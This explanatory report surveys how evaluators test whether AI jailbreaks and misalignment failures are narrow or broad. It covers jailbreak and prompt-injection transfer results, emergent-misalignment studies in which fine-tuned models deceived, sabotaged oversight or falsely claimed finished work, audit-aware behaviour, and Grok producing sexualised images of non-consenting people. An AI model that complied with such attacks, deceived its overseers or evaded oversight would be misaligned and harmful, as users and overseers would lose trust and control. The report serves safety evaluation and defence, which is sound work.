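Testers need to write down a grading standard before reading any answers, such as "names the planted flaw and the line it is on". When answers can't be checked mechanically, testers usually have another model judge them and compare a sample of its scores with human ones. Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.1's scores agreed best with theirs (correlation 0.86), though they had refined the judging instructions partly on Claude models' mistakes. GPT-5 often gave the same transcript different scores on different tries. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the same answers can yield very different failure rates under another judge or threshold.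 They used two judges from different model families and checked whether their ranking of models held up under other thresholds.

Finally, the tester has to set a stopping rule before the search starts. For example, the tester might plan to try 20 other requests, 30 rewordings and 50 random combinations ten times each, for a total of 1,000 attempts, and then try 20 further variants of anything that works. Without a rule, a developer can stop after a dozen failed attempts and announce that nothing else works, and a rival can keep searching until something does.

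### What the results would mean

Suppose the original prompt worked in eight attempts out of ten. The search could then turn out in several ways.

| Result of the search | Effect on the claim that the failure is narrow |
|---|---|
| No other request works, and no rewording does | Supports it for both requests and wording |
| No other request works, but most rewordings do | Supports it for requests, refutes it for wording |
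| Several unrelated requests work in most attempts | Refutes it for requests |
| Variants with one change all fail, but some random combinations work | Refutes it, though a one-at-a-time search would have supported it |
| Many variants work once or twice in ten attempts | Leaves it open until someone runs more attempts |
| By the end nothing works, including the original prompt | No effect, because the system has changed or the test is broken |

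To detect the situation in the last row, the tester reruns the original prompt at the end. A more demanding check is to plant a failure and see whether the search finds it. Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways and tested whether Bloom could tell these models from the ordinary versions. It could for nine of the ten behaviors, but not for self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

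To predict how untried variants will behave, the tester needs an explanation of the failure and a way to check it. Suppose the tester suspects that repair requests get through because the classifier passes anything that looks like routine maintenance. Other maintenance requests should then get through too, and openly hostile ones shouldn't. The tester writes these predictions down and tests them on new requests. If the predictions are wrong, the tester doesn't understand the weakness yet. If a search finds no other variants that get through, the strength of that evidence depends on how many the tester tried and how the tester chose them.

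### Why a root cause is harder to find in a model

An engineer tracing a bug in code can point to the line where a check is missing, search for similar lines and confirm the diagnosis by changing that line. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and no single number contains the rule about security reviews. An outside tester may not even know whether the model or a classifier let the request through.

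A model's failure is also easy to describe in the wrong terms. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the original team trained GPT-4o to write insecure code when users asked for help with programming. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, though most people would have called writing insecure code a narrow fault.

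Insecure code itself doesn't seem to have been the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect without any code by training GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every version became broadly misaligned. The model trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

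The effect doesn't always spread so far. Wang and colleagues trained a model in a way that led it to cheat on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but they found no broad misalignment.

A jailbreak doesn't retrain the model, so none of this shows that a prompt that unblocks one request will unblock others. Rao and colleagues' misaligned model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but they saw no strong change in its responses to a standard set of harmful requests. The finding matters more for faults that come from training, such as GPT-5.5's false claims to have finished an impossible programming task. Even if such a fault has a narrow cause, a developer can't infer that its effects are narrow.

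### What interpretability can add

Wang and colleagues used interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, to look for a common cause of their models' misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into components, in this case 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 components whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then turned each one up and down to see what happened.

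Ten components had strong effects. The most powerful, which the team named "toxic persona", corresponds to the speech of unpleasant characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained models. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. This is about as close as anyone has come to finding a root cause, because a single mechanism accounts for failures that came from car advice, legal advice and code. The component sometimes signalled a problem before the team's ordinary tests found any misbehaviour.

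*Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar result on one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It describes a structure shared by four unrelated subjects before any bad training. Blocking this structure during training prevented broad misalignment, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. If that holds up, testers could use this activity to choose which questions to try first.

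Other researchers are less convinced. Earlier work had reported a sudden change of direction in a model's trained weights as it became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw such a change in the first round of training but not in later rounds, and it didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises these explanations for relying on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of the model's internals. Domingues and colleagues describe three rival accounts, based on a hidden persona, on the intent that the training data implies, and on the training process itself. The evidence for each comes from a different mix of models and data, so the existing results don't show which is right.

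The methods also require access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have for commercial systems. These experiments traced the effects of training, but a developer could try something similar for a jailbreak by comparing the model's internal activity when the prompt works with its activity when a close rewording fails. If other requests produced the same difference, the developer would have reason to expect the jailbreak to work on them too.

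### Failures that standard questions miss

Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment with a small set of open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

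The effect was larger with code. The team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and even when the code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told the model to format its answers as Python text, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour caused by insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues could still trigger it with coding cues after 10,000 harmless examples.

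A tester should include variants that keep incidental features of the original failure, such as its subject or format, but change the request completely. Leaving these features out can make a failure look smaller than it is.

Domingues and colleagues found a related problem, which is that an overall failure rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours. They trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on about 400 test items each. They left out items on the same subject as the training data and compared most of the results with models trained on good answers to the same prompts. Because some misbehaviour was common before training, they measured each change as a share of the room left for it to rise:

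Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For instance, if a model deceived in 50% of its answers before training and 65.5% afterwards, Δ would be 0.155 / 0.5 = 0.31. This was the average shift in deception after training on one set of wrong mathematics answers. The same models scored 0.00 on the eight standard questions.

Those eight questions gave a fair idea of the total change. But among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores on them, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The effect of the narrow training also varied by model, from an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B's figure may be low partly because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. The team trained each combination only once, so some of the differences could be chance.

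### Generating variants automatically

Testers can use language models to write many of the variants, since writing hundreds by hand is slow. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave a language model one successful example of a jailbreak, had it summarise the strategy, and asked for new prompts in the same style aimed at other harmful requests. They repeated this to get 1,000 prompts for each of six strategies. This automates the step where a tester keeps the technique fixed and varies the request.

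To build a better filter, they trained a classifier on the generated prompts and tested it on two sets of attacks. It cut the success rate by 99.6% on new prompts using strategies from its training data, and by 93.6% on altered versions of those strategies, such as hiding a request in Morse code instead of the original cipher. Across both sets, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier was trained without generated prompts, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on 1,000 per strategy.

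A developer who tests only close copies of a reported prompt will overestimate how much of the problem the filter covers. Here the filter blocked 99.6% of attacks that used familiar strategies and 93.6% of those that used altered ones, so roughly one attack in 250 got through in the first group and one in 16 in the second. Even the 93.6% figure may overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers chose the alterations in advance, while real attackers could study the new filter and design around it. The target models, GPT-4o and two small open models, are also old by now.

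Peng and colleagues used the variants to train a defence, but a tester could measure how broad the vulnerability is by running the same 1,000 prompts against the unfixed system and recording how many work and on which requests. FAR.AI's randomly assembled jailbreaks are better suited to comparing systems, because most of them are unrelated to any particular report.

### Varying the whole scenario

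Some failures involve no attacker. For example, a model may lie about its work or act beyond its instructions during an ordinary job. There is no jailbreak prompt to reword in these cases, so testers vary the situation instead. With Anthropic's tool Petri, a researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, and an auditor model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic's first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios, which the company said was too few to explore many unusual cases.

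Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is. The researcher specifies the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios that might elicit it, runs them and reports how often it appeared. A setting controls how different the scenarios are. At 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct situations with four altered versions of each. A tester could use a low setting to see whether a failure still occurs after small changes and a high one to see whether it occurs in other situations.

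A model that recognises one of these audits as a test may behave better than it normally would, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in a search for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies, rewriting the scenarios to be more believable and adding a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together they produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But the greater realism also meant that some models no longer noticed the more subtly placed opportunities to misbehave. A low score could therefore mean either that a model declined to misbehave or that it didn't notice the opportunity.

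The third version of Petri, released in 2026, can test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use. Anthropic also handed the tool over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will see the results as neutral. Concern about neutrality was reasonable, since Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score in the first trial.

The choice of auditor can change the result as much as the choice of scenario. Gupta and colleagues had four auditor models act out the same scenarios with a model secretly instructed to become more and more peppy. With most auditors, the instructed model scored about six points higher than the ordinary version on a ten-point scale. With GPT-5, the difference was about one point, so a tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded there was little to find.

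## How is it tested whether a failure carries over to other models?

A variant search covers one system. To find out whether other systems have the same weakness, testers run a transfer test, in which they take a technique that worked on one model and try it on other models, versions or products. The results show how many systems the flaw affects and whether other developers also need to fix it.

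### The design of a transfer test

The results of a transfer test go in a table with a row for each technique and a column for each model. For each cell, the tester sends the same harmful requests the same number of times and scores the answers with the same grader. This invented example uses 20 requests, with ten attempts at each.

| What the tester sends | Model A, the source | Model B | Model C |
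|---|---|---|---|
| The plain requests | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| The exact jailbreak prompt | 60% | 3% | 80% |
| The same technique, reworked for each model | 65% | 45% | 80% |

Someone who tried only the exact prompt would conclude that the jailbreak doesn't transfer to model B, even though the technique works there nearly half the time. Model C answers most of the requests without any jailbreak, so the test shows little about whether the jailbreak transfers there. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also answer Amazon's repair request without a jailbreak, so Anthropic's tests on them measured uplift rather than transfer. The tester also reruns the prompt on model A, since a prompt that works 60% of the time there is unlikely to do much better elsewhere.

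Unequal numbers of attempts would distort the comparison, since a prompt that works one time in five has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) used this design on a large scale in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts from each of 20 publicly downloadable models. They warn that weak graders often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a jailbreak, even if it is harmless, which makes transfer look much more common than it is.

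A grader's mistakes distort a comparison between models mainly when its error rate differs from one model to another. Timm and colleagues checked their automated grader against human labels on 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The share was about the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, so the comparison between those two is fairly reliable. But the grader missed a third of the biology jailbreaks and only 11% of the cyber ones, so the paper's counts probably make biology safeguards look stronger than they are.

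### Exact prompts and general techniques

Research on transfer between language models largely goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used a computer search to find strings of characters that made small open models comply with harmful requests when added to the end of them. They then added the strings to 388 new requests and sent these to commercial models whose internals they had never seen.

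| Model | Plain request | One string | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The team checked eight answers per prompt from Google's PaLM-2 and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, but they set the GPT and Claude models to give the same answer every time. PaLM-2 may therefore look more vulnerable than GPT-4 partly because it had more chances to fail.

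The table also understates how well the technique transfers, because it covers only the exact strings. One researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that the strings had failed to unblock on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the reworded requests worked. Almost none of the strings worked on Claude 2, but the team got a harmful answer from it by starting with a word game that replaced the key terms. Tuning a string for too long on the source models made it transfer less well, presumably because it came to depend on quirks of those models.

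Exact prompts also go out of date because developers block the ones that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues therefore rewrote published jailbreaks instead of copying them, assuming the underlying mechanism would still work. A transfer test that reuses a well-known prompt word for word may only measure whether the developer has seen it.

### Why some jailbreaks transfer and others don't

Images gave a very different result from text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that accept pictures as well as text. They adjusted an image's pixels until a model given the image answered harmful requests. The image always worked on the attacked model but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same language model or vision component. An image tuned on eight models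 at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

The attack transferred only between nearly identical models, and only partially. When a second model differed from the attacked one only in some extra training data, the attack raised its score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Training the attacked model for longer also weakened the attack. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the model scored about 40% under attack, not far above the roughly 30% it scored without one. A routine update could therefore stop a jailbreak like this without anyone having found the weakness.

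Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that whether an attack carries over to other models depends on where it acts. Models trained on similar data give similar answers to the same text, but they encode the text differently internally. A text jailbreak acts on the input, which is the same for every model. In many vision-language models, an adapter converts the picture into the internal numbers of one language model, so tuning the picture is much like tuning those numbers directly.

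They prove this for a simple case. Let a network compute f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x, and w is a set of weights that turns the representation into an output. A second network computes exactly the same function, but its representation is a rotated copy of the first network's. Any change to x then has the same effect on both. Now suppose an attacker adds δ to the representation instead. This shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q describes the rotation. If the rotation is random and the attacker has chosen δ to do the most damage to the first network, the average size of the shift in the second network, as a fraction of the shift in the first, is about

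√(2 / πH)

where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the shift goes in the wrong direction for the attacker.

An attack that acts on text doesn't necessarily transfer between real models, which aren't rotated copies of one another. When the team tuned a piece of text on two vision-language models and tried it on 14 others, its success rate ranged from 0 to 100%. The rate tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with the two used for tuning.

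To compare how two models represent prompts, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each one, found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. They then checked how much the two models' lists overlapped. Whenever the overlap was high, strong jailbreaks on one model also tended to work on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some pairs of models with little overlap, so low overlap doesn't rule out transfer.

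To test whether similarity causes transfer, they trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In one of the three pairs, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks from the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it imitated, even though the training included none of that model's answers to harmful requests. This fits Zou and colleagues' observation that their strings worked especially well on GPT models. They had tuned the strings partly on Vicuna, a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers.

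These were open models with no separate classifiers. Two commercial models might share a weakness in their training, but a jailbreak that exploits it could fail on one because that developer's classifier catches it.

### Attacks on AI agents

Researchers have also run transfer tests on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Attackers often target agents with prompt injection. In the indirect form, they hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

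*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan held with UK AISI's sponsorship in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. One template, in which an attacker only had to swap in a new harmful task, worked in 45% to 58% of the jobs on three Google models and in 33% on models from Meta and Cohere. The organisers chose that template to illustrate how widely an attack can carry over, so most attacks presumably carry over less.

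Results from a later competition show the direction of transfer in more detail. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to fool, and the 44 attacks that had fooled it worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest to fool, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

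So if a jailbreak works on one of the best-defended models, other developers have good reason to worry, but a jailbreak that works on a weak model is poor evidence about strong ones. But the figure of 44 to 81% is based on only 44 attacks. Contestants could also reuse ideas across models, so they may have developed some of those attacks on weaker models first.

Many of the attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models they had originally worked on. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, a comparatively high rate. If an attack works only half the time on its original model, a single failure on another model is weak evidence that it doesn't transfer.

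One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, also worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios with minimal edits. Gray Swan has continued to run the contest, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds as recent as August 2026.

In the reruns, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, its successor from the same developer. The comparison is a little unfair to the older model, because the pool contained attacks that contestants had aimed at it and none aimed at the newer one. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. The researchers took at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked on it again, about 36% of the remaining attacks must have worked on it too, so Gemini 3 Pro was harder to fool with these attacks.

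### FAR.AI's count across four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard is the closest thing to a transfer test of recent commercial models. Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks on four flagship models with the same grader, using 360 harmful requests in all. To save money, they screened each jailbreak on eight requests per subject, then 24, and used all 72 only for the jailbreaks that passed.

Besides the 1,000 random jailbreaks, the test included 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together by hand without tailoring them to any one model. Of those 500, 385 were universal in at least one subject on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were universal in any subject on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are the basis for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's statement that two of the four models had "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks.

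The two counts add up to 616, but there were only 500 jailbreaks, so at least 116 were universal on both models. They may have worked in different subjects on each model, but that is still a lot of transfer between two companies' products. We can't infer the same about the random jailbreaks, because the 63 that worked on Grok might not include any of the 18 that worked on Gemini.

For the two models that withstood the attacks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak this way, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. The toolkit contained only fixed prompts, not methods that revise an attack based on the target's answers, which the team says can work particularly well on the best-defended models.

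They also compared model versions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. Ten of the handmade jailbreaks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the handmade jailbreaks worked about as well on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or better. An update can therefore fix a weakness in one subject and leave it in others, and a test confined to biology would have missed the remaining weaknesses.

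### 0DIN's catalogue

0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that also markets a tool for scanning models, keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tries them on each new release. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5 before Anthropic withdrew it.

Such a large drop suggests that Anthropic's newer systems block more of the old techniques. It's hard to conclude much more, because Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, the number of attempts or what counted as success. The 11 jailbreaks might be trivial if one mildly improper answer was enough, but they would be alarming if each had to unlock many dangerous requests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Opus 4.8, where 0DIN counted 91 working jailbreaks. These findings can both be right if 0DIN required much less for a jailbreak to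 count.

It's also unclear whether 0DIN finished testing Fable 5. Hall writes that the company did its run before access ended, but also that the end of access cut the testing short. If the testers had tried only an eighth of the catalogue, 11 successes would correspond to about 88 for the whole catalogue, nearly the same number as on Opus 4.8.

We'd also expect the count to fall between versions even if new jailbreaks were as easy to find as ever, because a catalogue contains known techniques, which developers can train their systems to block. A fairer comparison would give testers equal time to find new jailbreaks on each version. It would also help to know whether the 11 were among the 91. If they all were, they are old weaknesses that survived two releases, but any that weren't are weaknesses that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks.

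### Which system gave the answer?

A commercial product is a model plus its safeguards, and the same model name can refer to different systems depending on how and when someone uses it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes independent evaluators' tests of Fable 5 in June. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 answered the prompts that the classifiers flagged. In the programming tool Claude Code, the only sign of the switch was a separate log entry. Evaluators who used the API, the interface for programmers, got a refusal instead.

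On one set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when the evaluator, Vals AI, counted refusals as failures. The same substitution could produce a false success in a transfer test. If a classifier blocks a jailbreak on Fable 5 and the app passes it to Opus 4.8, which complies, a tester who doesn't check the log would report that the jailbreak works on Fable 5. Since 0DIN doesn't say which interface it used, some of its 11 successes could be answers from Opus 4.8.

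Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, describes two further problems for testers who switch on automatic fallback in the API. After a conversation has moved to the weaker model, later messages can go straight to that model for about an hour. And if a classifier interrupts an answer while it is streaming, the weaker model continues from the text so far, so one answer can come from two models. Testers can avoid both problems by leaving fallback off. The API also labels each classifier block with its subject, so testers can see whether the classifier or the model refused a request.

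Developers can also change a system without changing its name. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 before bringing it back on 1 July and now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. 0DIN tested Fable 5 before the classifier was added and FAR.AI tested it in mid-July, so their results describe different systems. A table of transfer results therefore needs a date and an interface for every column.

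The models' reasoning settings also matter. Timm and colleagues first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and the other two flagships at high. Models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, so the medium setting should have put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, but both still resisted the jailbreak.

### A flaw can be broad on one model only

The image jailbreaks show most clearly that a flaw can fail to transfer to other models and still be broad on its own model. Each image that Schaeffer and colleagues made unlocked a wide range of harmful requests on the model they had attacked, but almost none on any other.

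The same could happen with commercial products. If a jailbreak got Fable 5 to answer all 72 of FAR.AI's cyber requests but failed on every other company's model, an attacker would use Fable 5. The jailbreak might fail elsewhere only because the other companies have a classifier that recognises the wording, or because their models aren't capable enough to give a useful answer. Neither would make it less harmful on Fable 5.

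A failure that carries over to other models may still be limited to a narrow range of requests. For example, a prompt might get ten models to reveal how to pick one type of lock and have no other effect on any of them.

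## What have retests after a fix shown?

Some flaws carry over between models, but even a flaw that exists in only one model can survive its developer's attempt to fix it. Retesting after a fix is a good way to check how narrow a flaw was. Testers should find little after a developer blocks a narrow jailbreak, so if they soon find another that achieves the same result, the first was probably one instance of a wider weakness.

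Testers can rerun the reported prompt, repeat the variant search, or start a new search for any jailbreak that produces the same forbidden output. A new search gives the best evidence of whether the weakness is gone, but it takes skilled people and has no clear stopping point.

A jailbreak found after a fix may have a different cause from the old one. The fix may have introduced a new weakness, or the testers may have learned more about the system since the last round. Outsiders usually can't tell, because developers have good reason not to publish working jailbreaks.

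### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025

The best public record of repeated retesting comes from UK AISI's work with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began looking in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks of the biology safeguards in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until both products were out in August.

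UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the flaws had several causes. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product's code, some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and some by training its classifiers further. In one group of flaws, harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A better classifier wouldn't have helped, because the material would never have reached it.

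VentureBeat reports that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT agent. Finding six more after the first suggests that the first was not an isolated fault.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought that the safeguards became substantially stronger over the summer. By the end, a universal jailbreak that got past every layer required sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user who set off that many flags would probably have been banned before finishing.

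### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

UK AISI's published results on the next models concern cybersecurity. A GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop and worked on every query OpenAI supplied, as well as in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem.

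OpenAI also writes that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns, but this doesn't cover UK AISI's jailbreak. Rerunning a known jailbreak takes far less time than finding one, so UK AISI could presumably have checked the fix quickly once it had a working version. OpenAI mentions no later check in its account of GPT-5.5.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system between rounds in response to the jailbreaks UK AISI reported. OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, and that these often took only hours to develop. Some let the model complete long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't appear to reduce its capability on public tests of offensive hacking. By the launch on 9 July 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce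 and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI still expected others like them.

Each fix dealt with the jailbreaks already reported, and UK AISI then found others. The fixes therefore look narrow, although nobody had called these jailbreaks narrow. We would expect this result if the jailbreaks shared an underlying weakness that the fixes didn't reach, but also if GPT-5.6 had many separate weaknesses, which would hardly be more reassuring.

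OpenAI hasn't published how many jailbreaks UK AISI found in each round or how long each took. Those figures would show whether the fixes were helping. If there were only a handful of universal jailbreaks, each round should have taken longer than the last, and eventually UK AISI should have found none.

UK AISI needed sophisticated effort in late summer 2025 and only hours in 2026, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards got worse. The earlier work was on biology, where fewer people have an innocent reason to make the dangerous requests. The later work was on cyber, where programmers and defenders every day make requests that look like an attacker's, so the safeguards have to let more through. UK AISI had also had another year of practice, and on GPT-5.6 it could read the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforced.

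### Retests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rates it as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, the top level on its risk scale. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates the three kinds of retest more clearly than OpenAI's earlier documents do.

| What OpenAI tried on Astra | What it found |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from earlier testing | No material regressions, and no qualifying exploits from the cyber jailbreaks |
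| Systematic variations of known jailbreaks | No successful exploits |
| A search for new techniques | Additional jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits |

The exploit results come from ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The first two results suggest that OpenAI had fixed more than the exact prompts in its files. The third shows that a determined search could still get past the safeguards. OpenAI says it has also added mitigations for the new jailbreaks and continues to test those mitigations against new and adapted attacks.

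The three results aren't quite comparable. In the second row, a variation that got the model to do half the work of an attack would count as a failed attempt, while the jailbreaks in the third row seem to have counted as successes because they got some help from the model. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so an outsider would have found the same search harder.

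Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreaks in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, but those criteria seem to have become stricter since GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak passed the first check if it produced forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, testers had to show that it unlocked forbidden behaviour, and OpenAI used part of ExploitBench as the first screen for cyber jailbreaks. The stricter criteria could explain some of the drop to zero.

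UK AISI doesn't appear to have published a retest of the GPT-6 safeguards. The card's section on red-teaming for jailbreaks covers searches by OpenAI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the four private organisations, but doesn't include a UK AISI round. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure what the models can do but doesn't show whether the fixes work.

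A retest of the two smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, would be particularly informative. OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as the corresponding GPT-5.6 models, so they launched with broadly the same protections that UK AISI had bypassed in every round. The models themselves are better at refusing, and a retest would show how much that helps.

### Grok's image restrictions

The same question arises when users can get harmful output without a jailbreak. In January 2026, after a public outcry, Elon Musk's company xAI restricted its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. Among other changes, it blocked such images in Grok's public posts on the social network X. Nine Reuters reporters then tested the restrictions, and Reuters published the results in February.

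The reporters uploaded photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to turn them into sexualised or humiliating images. They often added that the person hadn't consented, was vulnerable, or would be degraded by the result. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the 55 prompts in the first batch. In a second batch later that month, it did so for 29 of 43.

Reuters found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing such images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them when a user asked in private. The restriction had therefore worked mainly where the public had seen the problem.

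Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% in the first batch to 67% in the second, but if nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Reuters couldn't establish why the rate was lower. Both batches came after xAI had begun restricting the images, so they don't show how often Grok would have complied before the restrictions.

Nine Reuters reporters got such images dozens of times, which is enough to refute the idea that the restrictions had solved the problem. Because the test involved only nine people choosing their own prompts, it can't show how often ordinary users get such images. Reuters also gave the same or very similar prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them refused, which makes it hard to argue that no developer could have done better.

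### When a fix fits the test

A fix can pass a retest and still leave the fault in place if the retest resembles the material used to make the fix. For example, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well, using a test made of fictional dilemmas in which the model could misbehave. When they trained a model on cases like those in the test, its test score improved, but its results on separate audits did not.

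Training that looked less like the test worked better. In one version, the model learned to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, and its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

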